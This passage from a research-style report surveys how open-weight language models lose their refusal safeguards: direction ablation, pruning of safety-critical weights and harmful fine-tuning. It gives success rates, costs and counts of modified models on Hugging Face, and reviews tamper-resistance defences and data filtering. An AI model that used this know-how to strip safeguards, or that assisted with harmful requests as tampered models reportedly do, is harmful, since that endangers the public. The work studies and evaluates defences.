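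The direction doesn't fully account for refusal. Llama-2 kept much of its resistance after the edit when it received Meta's standard safety instructions along with the conversation. The 7-billion-weight version complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with those instructions and 79.9% without them. Alibaba's Qwen models showed no such benefit. Whoever runs a downloaded copy of Llama decides what instructions it gets.

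*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions for different kinds. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. But strengthening or weakening any of these directions affects behaviour in much the same way, apparently because they share a core and differ in parts that affect the style of refusal. Suppressing one direction leaves other components of refusal in place, so control of refusal is less concentrated than the 2024 paper's title suggests, though the shared core is still a small target for someone tampering with the weights.

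Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, especially at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Developers could build on this recognition, but it doesn't stop the harmful answer by itself.

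It is uncertain how far all this applies to the best closed models. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to much larger or proprietary models, and that the direction they call refusal could instead represent something like "harm" or "danger". Outsiders can't check a closed model, because the access they would need would also let them remove its refusals.

### Safety depends on a small share of the weights

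In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2's chat model for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for general language tasks. These made up about 3% of the total. They also broke each table of weights into its independent components, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of the ranks were critical to safety in the same way.

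Removing either group raised the models' rate of failing to refuse from zero to over 90%. General ability declined modestly. The smaller model's average accuracy on six language tests started at 0.58 and stayed above 0.5. A gentler edit kept accuracy at 0.58 and produced a 71% failure rate in ordinary use. These rates may overstate the danger, because the researchers counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure, even if it contained nothing useful to a criminal.

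The 3% figure covers only the safety-critical weights left after excluding those that also serve general ability. When Wei and colleagues skipped that exclusion and removed the weights that scored highest for safety, accuracy on the language tests fell to about 0.35. So the weights that contribute most to safe answers also help the model write sensible text.

Wei and colleagues found that locking the critical weights during later training protected a model only against very slight changes. When they fine-tuned on ten harmless examples, locking about two-thirds of the weights reduced the failure rate from 53% to 23%. With a hundred examples, it reduced the rate only from 94% to 89%. Fine-tuning probably creates new routes from a harmful request to a harmful answer that bypass the old refusal mechanism. So developers can't protect a released model just by finding the right 3% of its weights,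 even if they could prevent anyone from changing them.

### Evidence against a separate safety region

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety has a distinct place in the model. If one subspace of the weights (a set of directions taken together) held safety and nothing else, a defender could block changes to it and let people fine-tune the rest freely. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with roughly one to seven billion weights.

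One study identified the directions in which alignment training had changed models' weights most. It then fine-tuned copies of each model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful training than for the mathematics. Instead, they improved mathematics and increased harmfulness more than random directions did. Any training seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

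Filtering out the alignment directions was no more selective. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful material, then removed the part of the change that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the mathematical ability that the fine-tuning was meant to add, and that ability fell faster than when they removed random directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues made two further comparisons to look for a safety region elsewhere. In the weights, changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training, and less with the alignment changes they were undoing. In the activations, two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with harmless prompts. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, which limits any defence based on isolating it.

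This contradicts a strong reading of the earlier results, in which a model has a self-contained safety part that can be removed, but it conflicts less with what the experiments measured. Harmful and harmless prompts can occupy the same broad region of the activations and still differ, on average, along one direction within it, and Arditi and colleagues needed only that one direction. Wei and colleagues also found heavy overlap between safety and general ability before they separated the two. A model can therefore have a fairly simple mechanism for refusing without storing everything that makes it safe in a separate place.

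Entanglement also doesn't make a model hard to tamper with. Harmful fine-tuning raised the average harmfulness score of Ponkshe and colleagues' smallest Llama model from 2.80 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, even though its safety was as entangled as any other model's. Someone tampering with a model needs only a change that alters its answers and doesn't have to find every weight involved in safety. The lack of a clean boundary is a serious problem for defenders, who want to preserve safety through every possible change.

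The opening words, the refusal direction and the critical weights are best understood as the same weakness seen in the text, the activations and the weights, respectively. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, many of them small, and Llama-2 appears repeatedly. Newer models could in principle be more robust.

### Modified models in circulation

Reports from 2026 suggest newer models have the same weakness. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The developer of the removal software told the newspaper that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The altered Llama answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss. This test shows the refusals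 are gone, but it is weaker evidence of whether the answers would help someone carry out an attack.

Removing safety training has also become cheaper. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an early study that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama-2 model for under $200 of computing, whereas Arditi and colleagues reported a cost of $5 for a model of that size. Automated software has since removed most of the need for expertise. Once someone posts a modified model, others can use it without repeating the work.

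Several people have tried to count the results:

| Who gives the figure | When | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, for models on Hugging Face altered by one method of editing the weights | May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Stokel-Walker, for models on Hugging Face with any of three labels for removed safeguards | July 2026 | More than 6,500 |
| The developer of one removal tool, for models made with it | May 2026 | More than 3,500, with 13 million downloads |

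The NPR count appears in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, and the July count in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The July count covers more labels than NPR's, so the difference between them doesn't show growth over the two months. The rise from about 600 to over 6,000 is more informative, although part of it may reflect people switching to this method from others. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a research group at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that models altered this way now outnumber those altered by other means.

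The download figure deserves more caution because it comes from someone with an interest in showing that his software is popular, and the Irish Times report includes no independent check. One person can download many models, or the same one several times, so 13 million downloads could mean far fewer users. Counts of models can also mislead, because one popular original can have many altered and compressed versions.

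How people use these models is harder to establish, since they run on private machines. WXXI News describes the evidence as anecdotal. It includes accounts on X that said they had made pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives. The models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the Nebraska centre, worries most that some altered models encourage users. He has seen them respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm. This would be expected if the edit removed the refusals but left the rest of the model's training as a friendly assistant in place.

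Hugging Face removed one altered model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that many others remained. Google told the Financial Times that the removal of safety training is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses models' capabilities before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk.

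## Training methods meant to survive tampering

Ordinary refusal training wasn't designed to resist tampering, and anyone who has a model's weights can undo it. Since 2023, researchers have tried to build models whose safeguards survive further training. A person who tampers with a model usually wants a copy that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such methods. Twelve are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three let it learn that behaviour but are meant to ruin its general ability in the process.

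### Simulating tampering during training

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model against simulated attacks before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed it mainly to stop people from restoring a model's knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The developer starts with a finished model, a body of hazardous text, a body of ordinary text and a set of simulated attacks. A preliminary round of training pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values, which lowers its score on questions about weapons to roughly the level of guessing. Fine-tuning easily undoes that step on its own, so the main training follows, in two nested loops:

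1. In the inner loop, the training program simulates an attacker. It takes the current weights and fine-tunes them on hazardous text for 64 updates.
2. At several points along the way, it measures how well the attack is going.
3. In the outer loop, it goes back to the weights from before the simulated attack and adjusts them so that the attack would have gone worse. The same adjustment corrects for any loss of ordinary ability.
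4. It repeats the process from the adjusted weights, 750 times in all for the weapons version.

The outer loop minimises this quantity:

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the weights that the developer will release, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over attacks. L_TR is large when an attack succeeds. L_retain is large when the model predicts ordinary text badly, or when its activations on that text drift from their earlier values. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and ability. Working out exactly how each weight affects the result of 64 later updates would take too much computing power. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + shift, and applies to the original weights whatever correction would help at the shifted ones.

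The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. An obvious candidate is to reward the model whenever the attacker's prediction error is high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error shot up during the attacker's first few updates and then fell again, so the attack still succeeded. They had more success with entropy:

H = −Σ p · log p

p is the probability that the tampered copy assigns to each possible next token, and the sum runs over all tokens. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so in the ideal case the tampered copy can only guess at random how a hazardous text continues. With this target, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish. A separate version of TAR for refusals instead rewards the tampered copy for still favoring a refusal over a harmful answer.

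Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually 500 updates long. They measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. They measured general ability with a broad knowledge test, leaving out subjects related to the hazardous knowledge. The table gives the figures from their revised paper, in per cent.

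| Hazardous subject | General ability, no defence | General ability with TAR | Hazard score, no defence | Hazard score with TAR, after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 28.6 |

On these averages TAR held up far better than earlier methods, with which the biosecurity score rose back above 60%. But TAR lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points, and making it more resistant reduced ability further. Raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 lowered the biosecurity score after tampering from 39.9% to 35.2%, but general ability fell from 62.5% to 54.7%. The refusal version achieved less. After tampering, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and the model's score on a test of conversation dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

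TAR's protection also depends on which attacks the developer thinks to simulate. A two-stage fine-tuning attack brought an early version's biosecurity score back to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added that attack to the simulated ones, the score fell to 29.7%. This suggests that developers can patch known weaknesses before release, but attackers can still look for unknown ones afterwards.

Honest users can still fine-tune a TAR model. Training the biosecurity version on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its hazard score by only 2. But when TAR withstood an attack, the tampered copy also lost much of its general ability, so a customer whose training data happened to contain hazardous text could cause the same loss.

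### Scrambling harmful representations

Representation noising, or RepNoise, works on the activations inside the model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, began from evidence that safety training mostly suppresses harmful abilities or routes around them, which makes them easy to recover. They wanted to remove the information itself. The developer supplies harmful questions with harmful answers, along with harmless text, and trains the model to minimise a loss with three parts:

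L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the model's prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves ordinary ability. L_harmful is the error on harmful answers, and it has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting them. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, and training reduces that distance in every layer.

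The noise term is based on an argument from information theory. Let X be a harmful text, Z the activations it produces and Y the output. The output depends on the text only through the activations, so I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If the activations on harmful text were pure noise, neither they nor the output would reveal anything about the text. Fine-tuning would then have no harmful structure to build on and would have to teach the harmful ability again.

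Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-chat with a classifier that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. Harmful fine-tuning raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack, while the RepNoise model never exceeded 0.13. When they removed RepNoise's noise term, the score reached 0.77. Additional training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection. They report that RepNoise does not reduce general capability and that the model can still learn harmless tasks.

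Circuit breakers, which have a similar aim, train a model so that its activations on harmful inputs are at right angles to the original model's. Later parts of the model should then be unable to turn those activations into a harmful answer. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, the method barely reduced ability, lowering the conversation score from 8.1 to 8.0. It also resists jailbreaks as long as the weights are unchanged. After fine-tuning, however, jailbreaks worked on the circuit-breaker model 84.8% of the time, more often than on the ordinary refusal-trained model. Circuit breakers therefore suit a closed model much better than one that anyone can download.

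### Making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

The name "self-destructing models" comes from a 2023 paper by Henderson and colleagues. Zloczower and colleagues group that paper's method with TAR because it is meant to block harmful learning, and use "self-destruction" for three newer methods that allow harmful learning but are meant to penalize it. For each of the three, the developer supplies both harmful and ordinary examples, and the released model should work normally until someone fine-tunes it to be harmful.

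CTRAP simulates one harmful update during safety training. It then trains the resulting copy to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, so that a real attacker who moves the weights in that direction should get a broken model. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent text on an unrelated, harmless subject. Later training it to give harmful answers should damage its general ability to follow instructions.

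SEAM builds in a conflict between harmful learning and ordinary ability, which a little calculus makes precise. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that error fastest, and let g_c be the same for ordinary tasks. An attacker reduces the harmful error by moving the weights a small distance η against g_h. The error on ordinary tasks then changes by approximately

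ΔL_c ≈ −η · (g_c · g_h)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the error on ordinary tasks goes up. SEAM trains the model to have this property. But the formula describes a small step from the released weights, and both gradients change as the weights move, so it does not guarantee the same effect over a long attack.

Training a model to self-destruct under attack also reduces its ability beforehand. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, CTRAP reduced average accuracy on four general tests from 0.664 to 0.574 before anyone attacked it. When Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned the CTRAP-trained model on harmful answers at the highest of three training speeds, its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and its accuracy fell to 0.501, which left the attacker with a somewhat worse model but far from a destroyed one.

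### The dispute over durability

TAR's original paper reported resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning updates in tests with 28 attacks. RepNoise models reportedly refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues, a group from Princeton and Google, re-tested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, posted in December 2024 and published as a conference paper in 2025. They used the models that the original teams had released and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that each team claimed to withstand.

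One small change was to shuffle the attacker's training examples, which the original RepNoise test always presented in the same order. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times in different orders, and at two of the three training speeds the most harmful result was about the same as for an undefended model. For TAR, the attacker's best of five runs raised the biosecurity score above 60% in all three attacks they repeated, close to the level before any defence. The originally reported numbers fell within the range of the new results, so the first tests were valid but did not show how much the results depended on chance.

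This randomness favours the attacker, who needs only one run to succeed. If a single run removes a safeguard with probability p, then n independent runs remove it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a defence holds in 70% of runs, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of breaking it.

Attacks were also more reliable with standard training software than with the original teams' own code. For TAR, Qi and colleagues found that this was probably because the first few updates of an attack were so large that they wrecked the model, which then looked well protected. With an ordinary adjustment to keep training stable, the attack largely restored the hazardous knowledge every time. At least part of TAR's resistance therefore seems to have come from numerical instability that a competent attacker can avoid.

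Other tests cast doubt on whether either method had removed any knowledge. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. TAR's biosecurity score also recovered after training on text the method was supposed to leave alone. Neither dataset contained the missing information, so most of it must still have been in the weights. An early TAR model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the question format changed.

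The original papers also summarised their tests in ways that made the defences look stronger. Of TAR's 28 biosecurity attacks, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning approach on one dataset. A kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources largely defeated TAR in both teams' experiments, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks and barely affected the average. In the RepNoise study, about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used for the defence and the attacks.

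Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these criticisms. They found hazardous material in the data meant to preserve ordinary ability, and retrained their models without it. They also traced the missing randomness to a software bug that made the test attacks reuse example orders from training. Their revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of updates, with results that were consistent up to 500 and varied by 1,000. The retrained model no longer revealed its knowledge when the question format changed, but Qi and colleagues found it overly sensitive to harmless biology questions, and its ability fell on a wider range of tasks than the original study covered.

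### Why resistance erodes

Some of the problems that Qi and colleagues found are mistakes that a careful team could fix. Zloczower and colleagues ask what happens when a defence works as intended and the attacker simply keeps training. They argue that all fifteen methods in their survey protect a model against a limited picture of the attacker. Several train it to stay safe under any change δ to its weights or activations up to some size ρ:

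minimise, over θ, the largest value of L(θ + δ) with |δ| ≤ ρ

An attacker who moves the weights further than ρ leaves the region that the training covered. TAR and similar methods simulate only short attacks, so they don't cover longer ones. RepNoise changes the activations that exist at release, but further training can produce new ones. The self-destruction methods link harmful behaviour to ordinary behaviour, but nothing maintains that link after release. A developer could prepare for longer attacks but must eventually publish the model, and the attacker then chooses how long to train it.

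To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model at three training speeds, with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples in each run. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully a model complies with harmful requests. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520.

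A good defence could still allow a slight rise in harmfulness, so comparing the final scores with those of undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest training speed, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so the defences often delayed the rise only briefly.

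VAA, which trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, did better. It kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but it lowered the model's accuracy at release from 0.664 to 0.425. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmful training at the highest speed raised harmfulness only to 0.241 by the end. It also cut accuracy from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would be left with a less capable model. By contrast, Llama-2 with a defence called Vaccine became both more harmful and more accurate under attack, apparently because it regained ability it had lost to the defence.

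The study ran each combination only once, with one dataset and one kind of attack, and it did not test TAR, RepNoise or any other method that tries to remove harmful information. VAA's success on Zephyr might not last under a longer attack. The argument that these defences rely on a limited picture of the attacker explains why such different methods fail in similar ways, but it does not prove that every possible defence must erode.

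### TamperBench

Developers of these defences have generally chosen their own attacks and metrics, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TAMPERBENCH*, and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were only pretrained, some were ordinary chat models, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR and circuit breakers.

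Hossain and colleagues tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to imitate a developer who damages a safeguard by accident. Six fine-tuned it on harmful material in different ways, and one disturbed its activations while it was running. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations. Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its starting value.

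The cap on lost ability keeps the results realistic. Without it, the search sometimes found models that complied with every request but had lost much of their ability. When the search optimized only for harmfulness, for instance, one form of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may be rated highly harmful but be of little practical use to a criminal.

Even with the cap, every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six harmful forms of fine-tuning produced similar averages across the models, from 0.76 to 0.84, so the high scores did not depend on one unusually effective attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so weak safety training explains much of its final 0.90.

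Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect on how harmful the models were after tampering. Qwen3 chat models were slightly less harmful than versions with only pretraining, but the reverse was true for Llama 3. The Llama chat models refused about as often as the pretrained versions and gave better answers when they complied. A safeguard's score after tampering therefore partly reflects how well the model answers questions in general.

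TAR had the best result of the five defended models, lowering the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives credit for specific and convincing answers, so part of TAR's improvement may come from the model being less able. CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, kept its general ability and was less harmful than the undefended model after accidental tampering, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.35. Under deliberate attacks, it did no better than the undefended model.

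Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences, using the settings from the original papers, and applied each to three models. Again, none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the models' ability. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, yet average harmfulness under deliberate attack was still at least 0.70. With SDD, the self-destruction method, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

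Hossain and colleagues tested whether the original settings were a poor fit by tuning two defences, TAR and a related method called Booster, against a deliberately weakened attack with at most 64 updates and only 2% harmful data. Tuning helped against this attack. With Booster, the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after tampering fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the pretrained Llama-3-8B fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. With TAR, the harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases. After the full-strength attack, however, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences.

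TamperBench has two main limits. First, most of its models have eight billion parameters or fewer, making them much smaller than the largest open-weight models. Early tests with one attack gave scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which suggests that size alone offers no protection, but two models are a small sample. Second, the experiments cover only defences meant to preserve refusals. They don't test methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, such as data filtering, and they don't directly refute the narrower claim that TAR held back weapons knowledge for 500 updates.

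### What a higher cost is worth

Supporters of these methods can reasonably reply that no defence is perfect. Rosati and colleagues consider a defence viable if an attacker would need more training than their resources allow. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR, but say that it increases the resources needed to begin an attack. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), Henderson and colleagues made a similar case for building protection into the weights, so that adapting a public model to harmful tasks takes more resources.

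Qi and colleagues want developers of AI safeguards to state limits as clear as those in safe ratings. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The comparison is useful for describing a defence but not the consequences of its failure, because a burglar has to open each safe separately, whereas a model with its safeguards removed is a file that anyone can copy.

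Suppose 1,000 people want a version of a model without safeguards. Of these, 990 would spend up to $100 on it and ten would spend up to $10,000. A new defence that raises the cost of removal from $5 to $1,000 would stop 99% of them, but only until one of the other ten removes the safeguards and posts the result for everyone to copy. When people share, removal has to cost more than anyone willing to post the result would pay, so the average attacker's budget hardly matters.

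There is also a limit to how much computing power a defence can make tampering require. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out attackers who could use a large fraction of the computing power used in pretraining, because they could train their own model without safeguards. Current defences fall far short of this limit, failing after hundreds or a few thousand training updates. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that some forms of tampering need no training at all.

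Partial resistance can still help because every new model needs a new attack, and a delay of several months between a model's release and the first good modified copy would give defenders a chance to prepare. None of the experiments here shows a delay long enough to matter against a skilled attacker, and any delay ends for everyone once one attacker shares such a copy.

For public weights, training a model to lose ability when its safeguards are removed is a more promising idea than making removal slower, because the damage is copied along with the file. If removal reliably halved a model's ability, everyone who downloaded the modified version would get the weaker model. The methods tested so far don't reliably do this, and the damage would also have to survive further training, since whoever removed the safeguards could try to repair it.

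A defence that reduces a model's ability affects honest users for as long as they use the model, while an attacker has to remove it only once. TAR lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18. A developer who accepted that drop would probably drive most users to an unprotected rival, which attackers could use too. The case for a partial defence is therefore strongest when it barely reduces ability and guards against accidents, as CRL did to some extent.

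Partial resistance is more useful in a closed model with a fine-tuning interface than in an open-weight model, because the provider controls the training and a customer who breaks the safeguard can't share the resulting weights. TamperBench's weakened attack, which uses few updates and a small share of harmful data, resembles what might get past those controls, and the tuned defences did help against it. If someone steals the weights, the provider loses those controls, and the defence has to withstand the same unlimited training as one in a public model.

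## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Data filtering is meant to produce a model that never learned dangerous knowledge, whereas tamper-resistant training tries to keep people from extracting knowledge the model already has. In the invented example of refusal training, 70% of the model's helpful answers were accurate, and filtering would lower that share. Someone with the weights can still remove every refusal, but the answers they get will often be wrong.

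Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model should also last longer as a safeguard than training the model to refuse. Training on ten examples can be enough to undo refusal training, because the examples only have to make the model use what it already knows. A subject like virology consists of thousands of facts, and training a model to be more willing doesn't supply any of them. Someone tampering with the model has to find the missing material, check that it is accurate and train on it until the model absorbs it.

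This argument assumes that the filter catches nearly everything, which is hard to achieve. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English web pages.

### Deep Ignorance

The fullest public test of the idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text and varied what the filter removed. As a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons, they used the subjects covered by the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that TAR's developers also used.

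Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and keeps those it labels harmless. Running both stages throughout training added less than 1% to the computation required.

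A "strong" version skips the classifier and drops every document the list flags. This removes about 8% of the text in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A "weak" version uses the classifier in the final stage and drops about 5% of the text there. Both versions replace the removed text, so every model trains on the same amount.

A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. The table gives the results before tampering, in per cent.

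| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored near chance when the answer options were hidden and about ten points above chance when they were shown. Either some knowledge got through the filter, or the models were still good at spotting a likely answer. Filtering barely changed their general ability.

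The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. For comparison, they added circuit breakers to the unfiltered model, with and without extra training against disturbed activations. Before tampering, these defences had suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering. Under tampering, the filtered models held up best in all but one comparison, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they outperformed the other defences more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly disabled the circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

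Casper said in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim goes further than the evidence, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used roughly 0.06% as much text as pretraining. According to the paper, anyone who can run a hundred updates can probably run thousands.

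O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the bottleneck instead. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They don't know how much effort an attacker would need to build a dataset that works. A single group that succeeded could still share the retrained model with everyone.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model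 may add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a model that can search for many papers and combine them.

Teaching the models false information didn't help either. When the researchers mixed rewritten papers full of errors into the final stage of training, the filtered models often did better on the biology tests, perhaps because the papers made them more familiar with the subject.

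All these results come from text-only models without chat training. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A more capable model might fill the gaps in its knowledge more easily.

### Anthropic's experiment and the effect of scale

Anthropic tried filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score:

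(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code and natural science did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy.

The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on test documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the team used a small fine-tuned classifier and tried adding Claude as a second check. The two-step filter slightly increased the model's weapons knowledge, possibly because real web pages differ from the artificial test documents. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

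Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Radford studied how the effect changes with scale. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They compared dropping whole documents with filtering individual tokens, which can remove a medical sentence from an otherwise useful page. One version of token filtering ignored the flagged tokens when adjusting the weights. Another also replaced those tokens with a placeholder in the model's input.

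They measured the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times more computing power a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. The slowdown was about 30 for document filtering at the largest size and more than 7,000 for token filtering with placeholders. On two medical exams, models with token filtering scored about as well as chance.

The slowdown grew with model size because extra computing power improved the filtered models' medical predictions less. Suppose prediction error falls as A · C^(−α) for unfiltered models and A · C^(−α′) for filtered ones, where α′ is smaller than α. Setting the two errors equal gives

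C / C₀ = C^(1 − α′/α)

This increases with C, which is encouraging for developers of large models. But it describes the effect of filtering during pretraining, not how hard it is to teach the subject afterwards. Someone fine-tuning a filtered model doesn't have to repeat its pretraining 7,000 times. The largest model here was also smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the trend might not hold for models as large as the best ones.

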